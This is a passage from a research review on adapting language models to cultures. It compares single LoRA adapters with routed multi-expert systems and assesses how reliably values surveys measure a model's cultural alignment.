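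The proof then treats each group's answers as a bell curve, so the data as a whole have two peaks. It treats the model as a single bell curve, with one centre and one width for all users. Training picks the centre and width that make the data most likely. Under these assumptions, the best centre is

μ = π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the groups' centres and π₁ and π₂ are their shares of the data. In the example, μ is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. The curve also has to widen to cover both groups, so its variance rises from 1 to 10. Very few people in either group would answer 5. If δ is the distance between the centres, an answer at the midpoint is about 2e^(−δ²/8) times as common as an answer at either peak. With δ = 6, that is about one forty-fifth.

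The algebra is correct, since a single bell curve fitted in this way always takes the mean and variance of its data. But the argument assumes that a language model behaves like a single bell curve, whereas a language model gives each possible answer its own probability. A model trained on the divorce data with no information about the user would do best by matching the data, with one peak at 2, another at 8 and almost nothing at 5. It would often be wrong about a particular user, but it wouldn't settle on the middle answer. The theorem's formal statement covers a broader family of distributions than bell curves, but it has the same problem. For a list of separate answers, the "mean" that training matches is the list of probabilities itself, which keeps both peaks.

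A model that is given the user's profile can do even better, putting its peak at 2 for members of one group and at 8 for members of the other. The mathematics doesn't require separate experts for this. The proof that CuMA escapes the collapse assumes that its router sorts users into the right groups, while the single model in the proof gives everybody the same curve. The theorem therefore compares a system that has information about the user with one that doesn't. A single adapter can also get this information from a profile in its prompt, and the paper's description of its training data suggests that the single adapters in the experiments did.

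Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the single bell curve simplifies their broader claim, which is that opposing corrections to shared weights pull a model towards an average. That may happen in practice, but only experiments can show it. Their evidence is that models with a single adapter spread their probability more widely over the answers than CuMA does, with an entropy of about 1.38 compared with 1.17. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 1.39, so the result suggests that the single-adapter models were close to undecided, and doesn't show that they favoured a middle answer. Conflicting values could explain the indecision, but poorly trained adapters would produce it too.

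### One adapter that responds to context

Other experiments suggest that a single adapter can handle much cultural variation if the prompt shows which culture applies. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on value judgements from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. They compared a separate adapter for each country with one shared adapter, using prompts that indicated the country.

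The shared adapter averaged 0.796 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.770 for the separate adapters. Part of this difference comes from 85 extra Sinhala questions in the shared adapter's training data. Without them, the shared adapter still scored 0.873 on Sri Lanka, while the separate one scored 0.834. It also did better on Indonesia (0.715 vs. 0.687) and scored about the same on China. Sri Lanka had only 203 training questions of its own, so it had the most to gain from the other countries' data. However, each country had its own set of questions in its own language, so the model rarely had to give opposite answers to the same question.

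The Indonesian data also contained conflict within a country, because the five people who answered each question often disagreed. Training on the majority answer gave an accuracy of 0.651. When Kotalawala and Jayatilleke kept all five answers as separate examples, accuracy rose to 0.689, even though the examples contradicted one another. The model could learn how opinion was divided, much as the model in the divorce example could learn both peaks.

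*CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to change their preferences according to context. When completing "A representative Korean dessert drink", a model should prefer *sikhye*, a sweet rice drink, to espresso. If the sentence is about someone drinking alone at home, nothing points to Korea and the model should favour neither. CoCoA scores the same pair of words in both kinds of sentence. One part of its training loss rewards a higher score for the local word when there is a cultural cue, and another penalises any gap between the two scores when there is no cue. A third part limits how far the gap can drift from its value in the original model. Because the word pair is the same in both kinds of sentence, the model can't meet these goals by favouring Korean words everywhere.

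The main measure is the percentage of pairs in which the Western word scores higher than the local one. Ideally this is 0 with a cue and 50 without. Across four base models and ten language settings, CoCoA lowered the figure from 43 to 24 with a cue and brought it to 50.2 without one. The test sentences and words were not in the training data. BiasEdit, a method designed to remove social stereotypes, did not distinguish between sentences with and without a cue. On Korean with Llama, it cut the figure from 47.0 to 20.8 with a cue and from 49.4 to 21.8 without one, so the model favoured Korean words in both cases. Telling Llama in the prompt that it had a particular cultural background barely changed its choices when there was a cue.

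CoCoA normally trains a separate adapter for each language setting, but Lee and colleagues also trained one on all ten together.

| Llama-3.1-8B, ten settings | With a cue (ideal 0) | Without a cue (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| One pooled adapter | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| Ten separate adapters | 15.2 | 50.3 |

The pooled adapter achieved about 91 per cent of the improvement with a cue. Without one, it was less balanced and leaned towards Western words. Some of that imbalance came from using the same loss settings for every language, since separate adapters with those settings averaged 53.5. The remaining 2.7 points may come from interference.

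Lee and colleagues also tested a way to reduce interference within an adapter. Their method checks whether the corrections from sentences with and without a cue point in opposing directions, and if so removes part of the conflict. Simply adding the corrections instead changed the results by 0.1 points with a cue and 0.4 points without, well within the margin of error. Opposing corrections evidently did little harm here, even though the same weights had to handle the two kinds of sentence differently.

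These results cover a fairly narrow skill, completing sentences about things such as food, drinks, names and places. They always compare a local word with a Western one, so they don't show that one adapter can keep Korean and Japanese customs apart. CoCoA also seems to have learned mainly what to avoid. When there was a cue, the Western word's score fell by 6.87 on a logarithmic scale, while the local word's rose by only 0.21. The model learned not to suggest espresso as a traditional Korean drink, but became hardly any more likely to suggest *sikhye*.

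### When the user's culture is uncertain

Sentences with no cultural cue are common in ordinary use, and CuMA handles them by using a profile of the user that includes religion and ethnicity, which many people would not want to give to a chatbot. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may be incomplete, inaccurate or unavailable for privacy reasons, and suggest inferring the attributes instead. Users would not have to fill in a form, but the system would be guessing their religion or ethnicity, perhaps without their knowledge. The profile and routing also take time. On Qwen, the smaller CuMA took 125 milliseconds to produce its first token, compared with 46 for a single adapter, and then wrote about a fifth more slowly.

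Another approach is to present several cultures' views in one answer. *Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one expert for each of 20 countries. The system compares a query's topic and the user's profile with a description of each expert, runs up to five of the closest matches, and combines their replies into one short answer. For a question about how much it matters if one's neighbours are drug addicts, it used the experts for the United States, Vietnam, India, Thailand and China. It answered that Americans increasingly see addiction as a matter of public health, while the Asian countries put more emphasis on harmony and privacy. This avoids choosing one norm for the user, but it still reduces each country to a single view.

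The abstract describes the experts as soft prompts, trained strings of artificial tokens like those of Masoud and colleagues, but the paper's discussion says they rely on prompt engineering. They appear to be one model, IBM's Granite 3.3, with written instructions to represent different countries. If so, they can draw only on information about each country that Granite already contains.

The main result is a rise in "cultural alignment" from 0.208 to 0.820, where alignment is the share of expert replies whose country appears on a list of relevant regions drawn up by another part of the system. This does not measure the quality of the answers, since a reply from the Vietnamese expert counts as aligned if Vietnam is on the list, even if what it says about Vietnam is wrong. The baseline was a single model with no country experts, so it had little chance of scoring well. The full system took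 45 seconds per answer, compared with 6 for the baseline. Feng and colleagues leave it to future work to have people who know these cultures help examine the experts' behaviour.

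## Do several experts do better than one adapter?

Several experts sometimes do better than one adapter, but their advantage often shrinks or disappears when the single adapter is as large and as well tuned as the multi-expert system. In the broadest multilingual comparison so far, neither plain LoRA nor routed experts did consistently better. Nobody has yet run a fully fair test for cultural tuning. Matina reports no single-adapter control, and CuMA outperforms single adapters by large margins, but those adapters seem poorly trained.

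If a router weighted four rank-8 experts the same way for every input, their corrections would add up to one fixed matrix, which a single rank-32 adapter with the same number of parameters could also produce. Any advantage of several experts over one adapter must therefore come from applying different corrections to different inputs, or from training that finds better corrections.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

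A fair comparison uses the same base model and training data for every method. It also gives each method a similar number of trainable weights, a similar amount of computation and equal care in choosing settings.

Researchers usually match the number of trainable weights by changing the rank. *MoE²-LoRA* (2026), for example, raised the rank of a rival method from 16 to 22 on one base model so that it had about as many trainable weights as the others. It also tuned each method's settings on held-out data. Even matched totals can mislead, because a system with top-k routing may train 54 million weights but use only 14 million of them for any one token.

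Routing can also be slow. In a comparison by He and colleagues, which used the same Llama-3.1-8B training job for each method, plain LoRA finished in 4 hours 42 minutes, while LoRAMoE, a routed method with eight experts of rank 1, took 36 hours 31 minutes. With six experts, and about as many trainable weights as plain LoRA, LoRAMoE still took almost 28 hours. Better code or larger batches could narrow the gap, but it makes a fair comparison difficult, because slower methods see less text if training time is fixed and use more computation if the amount of text is fixed.

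Tuning effort is the easiest condition to overlook. On school maths problems, He and colleagues found that a variant called LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA by 64.1 to 52.8 at a very low learning rate. A researcher who tried only that rate would have reported an 11-point improvement. With each method at its best learning rate, the top variant led plain LoRA by only 0.08 points. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, after thorough tuning, the best scores of nine LoRA variants were within 1 to 2 per cent of plain LoRA's.

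He and colleagues also tested two routed methods, LoRAMoE and GOAT, on a set of English language-understanding tasks. At most learning rates, neither beat plain LoRA. He and colleagues suggest that dividing a small number of weights among experts leaves too few active at once. But each model in this test learned only one task, so the experts had no competing tasks to separate. Routing should be most likely to help on mixed data.

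### Giving the single adapter a higher rank

Liu, Chang and Wu (2025), in *From Isolation to Alignment*, compared plain LoRA with HydraLoRA, which has a shared A matrix, and R-LoRA, a similar design that encourages the B matrices to differ. They trained Llama-2 models on examples from ten categories of task, then tested them on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

| Method | Trainable weights, as share of base model | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
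|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.06% | 37.05 | 40.73 |
| HydraLoRA | 0.34% | 41.46 | 44.31 |
| R-LoRA | 0.34% | 42.24 | 44.96 |
| LoRA, rank 30 | 0.34% | 42.21 | 45.02 |

HydraLoRA appears to gain about four points over the rank-8 adapter, but it does slightly worse than a single adapter of equal size. The extra weights therefore explain its lead over the rank-8 adapter better than the router does.

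The single adapter compared less well on another set of eight reasoning tasks. With Qwen2.5-3B, plain LoRA averaged 76.5, HydraLoRA 76.8 and R-LoRA 78.0, although all three had the same number of trainable weights. The order was the same with a larger Qwen model, where R-LoRA beat plain LoRA by 1.3 points.

Liu and colleagues also removed the routers and added the outputs of the B matrices. On five tasks, HydraLoRA's average fell from 74.0 to 73.6, while R-LoRA's rose from 74.7 to 75.5. Without a router, the B matrices add up to one matrix after training, so the finished system is an ordinary adapter with the same rank as the shared A matrix. Since it has no extra flexibility in use, R-LoRA's improvement must come from how it was trained. Liu and colleagues credit its separate dropout for each B matrix, which hides random parts of the input during training. In their tests, removing the dropout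 lowered the score by 1.6 points.

Earlier, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) had found in *MultiLoRA* that several parallel LoRA modules beat a single one on a mixture of instruction following, language understanding and world knowledge. They argued that a few strong directions dominate a single adapter's correction, which makes it poorly suited to a mixture of tasks. However, they also changed the starting values of the matrices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of modules.

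Plain LoRA also did well in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), averaging 68.5 per cent compared with 65.7 for a method called MoE-LoRA. The base models in that study already contained experts, so adding low-rank experts may help them less. Matina and most of the cultural systems described above use base models without built-in experts.

### Eight methods and up to 200 languages

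None of these comparisons covers many languages. Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, filled this gap by training plain LoRA and seven multi-expert methods on web text, all with a frozen Llama-3.1-8B as the base model. They completed 146 training runs, in three stages:

- 110 short runs on ten languages, varying either the rank or the number of experts
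- 22 longer runs on the same languages, combining the best values
- 14 large runs, seven with 96 languages and seven with 200

The large runs used the five best configurations from the second stage and two plain LoRA adapters. Srivastava and colleagues compared these seven with the base model on four tests: reading comprehension, fit to translated text, and two kinds of text classification.

These tests use different units, so the main summary is each system's average rank. For each language in a test, the eight systems rank from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The ranks are averaged within each test, and then the four tests count equally. With 96 languages, the base model averaged 2.08 for reading, 6.87 for translated text, 4.00 for topic classification and 5.24 for the other classification test, and 4.55 overall. A system with a middling overall average can therefore be close to best on one test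 and close to worst on another. Ranks also ignore the size of a win, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten points.

| System | Trainable weights (millions) | Tokens seen, 200 languages (billions) | Average position, 96 languages | Average position, 200 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOELoRA, 32 experts | 54.5 | 0.50 | 3.61 | 4.29 |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 5.2 | 2.40 | 3.88 | 4.71 |
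| MOELoRA, 16 experts | 27.3 | 0.78 | 3.89 | 5.55 |
| MTL-LoRA | 190.0 | 1.50 | 4.54 | 4.62 |
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| HydraLoRA | 34.5 | 1.07 | 4.75 | 3.45 |
| AdaMoE | 71.8 | 0.51 | 5.21 | 4.95 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.5 | 2.40 | 5.58 | 4.19 |

The base model came fifth of eight with 96 languages and third with 200, so several days of training on four graphics processors often produced a model that was no better overall. A plain LoRA adapter came second both times, despite having far fewer trainable weights than the routed systems. The second-place adapter had rank 2 with 96 languages and rank 4 with 200. The rank-4 adapter came last with 96 languages, so nobody could have known in advance which rank to choose.

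The best evidence for several experts is HydraLoRA's result with 200 languages. HydraLoRA beat the base model on translated text and raised topic classification scores by a median of 3.9 points, while the rank-2 adapter lost 13.2 points on the same test. But on the other classification test, only the two plain adapters beat the base model by a statistically significant margin.

All the large runs in each group ran for the same number of hours, so faster methods processed more text. With 200 languages, plain LoRA processed almost five times as many tokens as MOELoRA with 32 experts. This comparison is reasonable for a developer with a fixed amount of computing time, but it can't show which design would learn more from the same text.

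### Why the small tests picked different winners

In the short runs, MOELoRA and AdaMoE led the six methods that Srivastava and colleagues tested at every rank from 2 to 64, and plain LoRA came fifth. MTL-LoRA came first in the longer ten-language runs. Five configurations went on to the large runs, with 96 and 200 languages, and MTL-LoRA finished third of the five in both. MOELoRA with 16 experts was second of the five in the ten-language runs but last with 200 languages. The ten-language order had a correlation of 0.30 with the 96-language order and −0.10 with the 200-language order, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

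One reason is that the five were close together from the start. Only the translated-text test separated the top three in the ten-language runs, so small random differences in training could have decided the rest of the order. The larger runs also changed the languages, the length of training and the mixture of text at the same time. Srivastava and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they can't separate the effects of these changes from random variation between runs. Plain LoRA also changed position, so routing wasn't the only source of instability.

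The settings may have favoured some methods too. Srivastava and colleagues describe using the same learning rate, 0.0002, for all methods, but He and colleagues found that the best rate often differs between methods. The large MTL-LoRA run was released under a name containing "lr5e5", which suggests that it used 0.00005 instead. HMoRA also multiplies its correction by a factor that grows with rank, from 2.8 at rank 2 to 16 at rank 64, while the factor stayed at 2 for the other low-rank methods. HMoRA came last in the short runs, possibly because its corrections were too strong.

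Someone building a cultural model should run the final comparison at full scale. A small trial can rule out settings that fail to train, but a plain adapter should stay in the comparison even if it does badly in the trial.

### What the adapted models forgot

All fourteen large runs made reading comprehension worse. The median loss was between 1.4 and 3.4 percentage points, or roughly 7 to 18 per cent of the base model's margin over random guessing. Losing an existing ability during new training is called forgetting, and routing did not clearly reduce it. Plain LoRA at rank 2 had the smallest loss with 96 languages, and AdaMoE had the largest loss in both groups.

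Thirteen of the fourteen runs improved the fit to translated text, measured as the number of bits needed to encode each byte of a reference translation. The number falls when the model predicts the text better. The median improvement in these thirteen runs was small, between 0.4 and 1.4 per cent. The models didn't have to translate anything, so the result doesn't show that their translations got better.

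The two results may have the same cause. Continued pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of ordinary text, which is close to what the translation score measures. The reading test requires choosing the right answer to a question about a passage, and the model did not practice this directly during training. Srivastava and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it. They suggest that some training on text like the base model's original data might help preserve its abilities.

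Training helped most in languages that the base model handled badly. On three of the four tests, the correlation between the base model's score and the change after training was between −0.58 and −0.80. Part of this pattern can arise by chance, because an unluckily low first score tends to be followed by a higher one. To check for this, Srivastava and colleagues predicted the gain on each test from the base model's score on a different test, and the pattern remained on the same three tests. When trained on 96 languages, AdaMoE beat the base model in 66 per cent of comparisons on low-resource languages, but in only 33 per cent on high-resource ones.

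Forgetting caused by an adapter is reversible, because switching the adapter off restores the base model. Matina's classifier switches the adapters off for prompts it labels "other", which is an advantage over leaving one adapter on all the time. A developer could get the same advantage with a single adapter and a classifier that decides only whether to use it.

### Rank 2 or rank 256?

In the multilingual study's short runs, rank 2 had the best average position among the six ranks (2.49, where 1 is best), followed by rank 8 (2.72). Rank 64 had the worst (5.00). Matina's experts have ranks from 32 to 256. Its tourism expert has the highest, which is 128 times the rank that did best in the multilingual study.

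The difference in aims may explain much of this. Srivastava and colleagues trained briefly on general web text and used broad tests, on which a small adjustment that leaves existing abilities intact does well. Ranks 32 and 64 did much worse than ranks 2 to 16 on reading comprehension, where forgetting was most visible. Matina's cultural experts had to learn particular facts about dishes and places, and they trained on the same material several times. Judges then scored them only on their own subjects. The blind comparison wouldn't have shown whether the tourism expert had become worse at algebra, but the classifier should usually keep algebra questions away from that expert anyway.

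The two sets of ranks also aren't directly comparable. Srivastava and colleagues count the rank of each expert, so MOELoRA with 32 experts of rank 2 has a total rank of 64. They also used the same learning rate and scaling factor at every rank, which may have made the larger adapters change the model too much. Neither study shows what rank an adapter needs to learn a culture. The Matina team published no comparison of different ranks.

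Srivastava and colleagues used one base model and tested only 136 of the 200 training languages. More importantly for cultural tuning, they used only continued pretraining, with no example answers or preference pairs, and none of their four tests covered customs or values. An adapter could get better at predicting Persian text without learning Persian customs, such as when a guest should refuse a second helping.

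### Keeping an adapter away from the wrong group

A study of values by Czolgowski and Iyasele gives a clearer reason to use separate adapters. Their adapter for Bielik-11B, described earlier, improved the match for all five American groups it targeted. The test was a single question about the importance of God, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the training questions had left out religion.

It seems to have learned mainly to give higher answers for every group. Americans average 6.7 on this question, Slovaks 6.4 and Chinese respondents 2.8. After training, misalignment fell by 10.4 per cent for Slovak groups but rose by 50.2 per cent for Chinese groups, and 20 of the 23 Chinese groups got worse. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, it rose by 251 per cent. The average change over all 58 groups outside the training set was small and not statistically significant, because gains in one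 country offset losses in another.

A router that applied the adapter only to Americans would have prevented the damage to the Chinese groups, but it would also have lost the improvement for Slovaks, who benefited from an adapter trained on another country. Sharing an adapter between groups with similar answers may therefore be better than giving each country its own, although groups that agree about religion may disagree about other things.

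Separate adapters also can't help if the training fails. When Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Qwen3-4B on its five worst-matched Chinese groups, misalignment rose by 13.9 per cent for those groups and by 27.6 per cent for other Chinese groups, but fell for American groups. A router that correctly sent Chinese users to this adapter would have given them worse answers than the base model. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the model was too small or that its earlier preference training made it hard to change, but they can't separate these explanations.

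The experiment doesn't show that one adapter can't serve several countries. The prompts named each person's country, so an adapter could in principle have learned to raise its answers for Americans and lower them for Chinese people, but Bielik's adapter had no Chinese examples to learn this from. A fair test would compare the set of national adapters with one adapter trained on all three countries, with the same total number of examples and weights. Czolgowski and Iyasele did not train one.

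## Can a values survey show what culture a model has?

A values survey can show how closely a model's answers to particular questions match those of a country's people, but a close match is weaker evidence of the model's culture than it seems. Small changes in how researchers ask a question can change the model's answers by as much as people's answers differ between countries, and a model trained on survey answers can score well without behaving differently outside the survey. Much of the evidence on cultural tuning depends on survey scores.

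### From an answer to a score

The simplest score is the gap between a model's answer and a country's average. On Czolgowski and Iyasele's question about God, a model that answers 7 out of 10 is 0.3 points from the American average of 6.7 and 4.2 points from the Chinese average of 2.8. Dividing each gap by 9, the largest possible gap, gives 0.03 and 0.47. Averaging these scaled gaps over many questions gives an overall score for each country.

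The other common method places the model on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from survey data. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects attitudes to religion, authority and family. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. A country's position depends on answers to ten questions about happiness, trust, authority, signing petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national priorities and the qualities children should learn.

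The usual procedure comes from Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, whose 2024 version placed five GPT models on the map:

1. They put each question to the model with an instruction such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", in ten different wordings. The model had to reply with only a number or an option.
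2. They standardised each answer by subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation. If people average 7 with a standard deviation of 3, an answer of 1 becomes −2.
3. They combined the ten results into two scores, PC1 and PC2. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers that account for most of the variation among people.
4. They converted the scores to map positions with the survey's official formulas, x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01, and averaged over the ten wordings.
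5. They measured the straight-line distance to each country. A model at (3, 1) is 5 units from a country at (0, −3).

GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Prompting GPT-4o to answer as a person born and living in a given country lowered the average distance across the 107 countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance from Finland, which had been the closest match, rose to 2.43.

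The map's two axes account for only 39 per cent of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so two models at the same point may disagree on several of them. Some of the questions also suit a model poorly because it has no nationality to be proud of and has never signed a petition. *Measuring the Machine* similarly notes that some survey questions concern people's experiences more than their values.

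### Three tests of survey scores

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind these scores on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet: that a model's answers are stable, that a model that matches a culture on some values will match it on others, and that prompts can steer a model to a particular culture. They concluded that none of these assumptions holds in general, but their evidence is strongest on stability.

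A test of stability used 180 questions with human answers from 15 countries. The model received the answer options in ascending or descending order and had to reply with either an option's number or its text. Neither change affects the meaning of the question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format changes often had a larger effect than that.

They also tested stability with a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with opposite leanings, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. Asking for a reason before the rating had an effect of 0.770 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on power distance (acceptance of hierarchy). Changing the number of points on the rating scale had an effect of 0.088 at most. Some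 apparent preferences are therefore much more stable than others, and replacing direct questions with decisions doesn't remove the instability.

Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

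The earlier paper *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* reached a more favourable conclusion. It used a different values questionnaire, gave it to four models several times, and found their answers stable. However, repeating the same questionnaire doesn't show how much the answers depend on its format.

For the second assumption, each of the five models answered Hofstede's 24-question survey on behalf of 13 countries. Khan and colleagues clustered the 65 countries using all six dimensions, then using every smaller combination, and measured how well the clusters agreed, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Agreement was close to chance with only one or a few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with most of them, unsurprisingly, since the two sets of clusters then shared most of their data.

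Human survey data showed the same pattern, so judging any culture by one or two dimensions can mislead, whether the answers come from people or models. The study also assigned each country to only one model, so it can't separate differences between models from differences between countries.

For the third assumption, the models answered the 180 questions while playing a typical person from each of the 15 countries. On average, their answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt optimised on half of the questions and their human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94.

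These ratios probably exaggerate the failure, because the human figures appear to be national averages, while a model had to pick one of four options. If two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on a question, the nearest options are 0.33 and 0.67. The best possible answer for either country, whether from a model or a real person, is then off by 0.12, which is more than the 0.10 between the countries.

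### Asking for a whole population

One way to avoid this problem is to ask the model how a country's people would divide among the answers. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to do this for the ten map questions in 40 countries. If a model predicts that 30, 50, 15 and 5 per cent of people would choose options 1 to 4, its average is 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 1.95, which can be compared directly with the country's own average. They repeated each query ten times and took the mean.

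When the prompt named the country, the models were 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when it didn't. This map has smaller units than the one Tao and colleagues used, and the average country is only 0.40 from its centre. Of the 40 countries, Iran had the smallest error, at 0.09, and Thailand the largest, at 0.40. Prompts can therefore steer recent models fairly well, although the improvement over earlier studies could come from either the different models or the different method.

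This way of asking may also be less sensitive to wording. Daryani and colleagues cite *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), which found correlations above 0.96 between the distributions that models gave under different prompts. Even with a correlation that high, the average could shift modestly between prompts.

But predicting Iranians' answers shows only that a model has information about their opinions, not that it applies them. It may even have learned the figures from published survey results. Survey results also go out of date. The latest survey wave for Iran dates from 2020 and covers 1,499 people. When the prompt gave no year, the models' portrayals of countries best matched surveys that were, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one.

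### Measuring the noise

Nguyen and Ahmad asked whether survey answers are steady enough to tell one model from another. They put the ten map questions to 12 models, repeating one prompt ten times with different random seeds. They then tried 30 prompts, with ten wordings in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. A friendly prompt might include "We'd love to hear what you think", while a combative one might tell the model to answer "directly and decisively". For each model and question, they calculated

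noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over prompts) ÷ spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. The models' average answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), had a spread of 2.16. The last column below shows the ratio if the two kinds of noise are independent and are therefore combined as the square root of the sum of their squares.

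| Model | Spread over repeats | Spread over prompts | Ratio | Ratio if noise is independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Phi3-Mini | 1.40 | 1.51 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| Yi-6B | 1.95 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.15 |

A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another, so a single answer is weak evidence of how that model compares with the rest. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question, or 42 per cent. Even a large model such as GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions.

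Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. The larger shift is about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study. But the units may not be equivalent, because Nguyen and Ahmad built their map from national averages, while Tao and colleagues used individual answers.

The count of 49 is strict because adding the two spreads assumes the largest possible noise. If the spreads are independent, Phi3-Mini passes too. The ratio also describes a single answer, and averaging over many prompts would cancel much of the random variation, but not a bias that most of the prompts share. For example, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models towards self-expression and secular values on average.

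The ratio is also limited because its denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal, actually measures differences between models. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio could be high even when that answer clearly fits Sweden better than Jordan. Khan and colleagues' comparison with differences between countries is more relevant to whether a model matches a particular culture.

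A low ratio doesn't make a score meaningful either. GPT-4o-mini's answers to six of the ten questions stayed the same under every seed and prompt, but they would also have done so if the model always picked the first option.

Some models wouldn't answer certain questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 prompts, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place it on the map. Matina is built on this model, so the same procedure couldn't have measured how far Matina's training moved it. Refusals can also mislead studies of tuning, because an adapter that only stopped the model from refusing could appear to have changed its values.

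### Is a survey average a culture?

Even perfectly stable answers might measure the wrong thing. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that survey statistics are a poor guide to what a group regards as its culture. Their example is fado, a kind of Portuguese song that people enjoy whatever their education, so breaking survey answers down by education would miss its place in Portuguese life. The World Values Survey hardly covers manners, songs or jokes. A model could match Iran on all ten map questions and still misread Iranian manners by accepting the taxi driver's offer of a free ride.

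Branco and colleagues had nine students write questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, without mentioning the country. On these 327 questions, a 70-billion-weight model tuned for European Portuguese scored 40 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the Llama model it was built on. On more conventional cultural questions, the tuned model scored 52 per cent and the Llama model 50 per cent. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to assume a Portuguese context raised its score on the students' questions from 36 to 78 per cent, so it could answer many of them but didn't assume that context by default.

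These questions also have limits. The examples in the guidelines include the name of the first king and the year of the republican revolution, which are closer to school history than to custom. Nine students also can't show how opinion on divorce is divided across a country.

The main argument for using surveys is that without large ones, researchers would have little to check claims about national values against. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) defends the World Values Survey as the most comprehensive source available, with carefully translated questions and a global reach that regional surveys such as Afrobarometer lack. It concedes that the results represent a country's mainstream views, not all of them. Pew's international polls are a partial alternative.

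*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that independent studies at different times have recovered axes similar to the map's. This is a good reason to use the map to describe people, whose survey answers have some connection with what they do, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same connection in models.

### Training and testing on the same survey

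Survey scores are harder to interpret when the model was trained on data from the same survey. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's people agree with a statement. A model trained on some of their answers can learn to say "agree" and will be right for about 70 per cent of the people it hasn't seen, without learning anything it could apply to a different question. CuMA's survey scores should be read with this in mind because its training and test examples came from the same benchmark.

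Testing a model on questions it wasn't trained on helps, but the prompts can still contain information about the answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on 15 questions from the survey and tested them on six others. The best model's accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent for always giving each question's most common answer. But every prompt described the respondent's values using indices that drew on two of the six test questions, so part of what the model had to predict was already in the prompt. Ziaei discloses this overlap.

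Prompts can also be fitted to a survey. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic search for prompts that reduce a model's distance from survey results. The prompts it found beat hand-written ones in most settings, but a prompt chosen to reduce that distance may not improve the model's other behaviour.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that survey training may not carry over. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on survey answers for each of ten cultures, then tested the adapters on classifying texts, mostly as offensive or not. With the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, average F1 rose from 23.8 to 27.2, but this may only reflect better instruction following, because the share of unusable replies also fell, from 20.1 to 14.7 per cent. With the instruction-tuned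 version, unusable replies fell by half but F1 dropped from 30.0 to 28.0.

The adapters didn't specialise clearly either. For each culture, Adilazuarda and colleagues divided the score of its own adapter by the best score any adapter got on that culture's test. For example, if the Korean adapter scored 30 on the Korean test and the best adapter, the Arabic one, scored 40, the result for Korean would be 0.75. The average over the ten cultures was 0.76 for the instruction-tuned Llama, so another culture's adapter often did better. A high average would have been harder to interpret, because ten identical adapters would also score 1.

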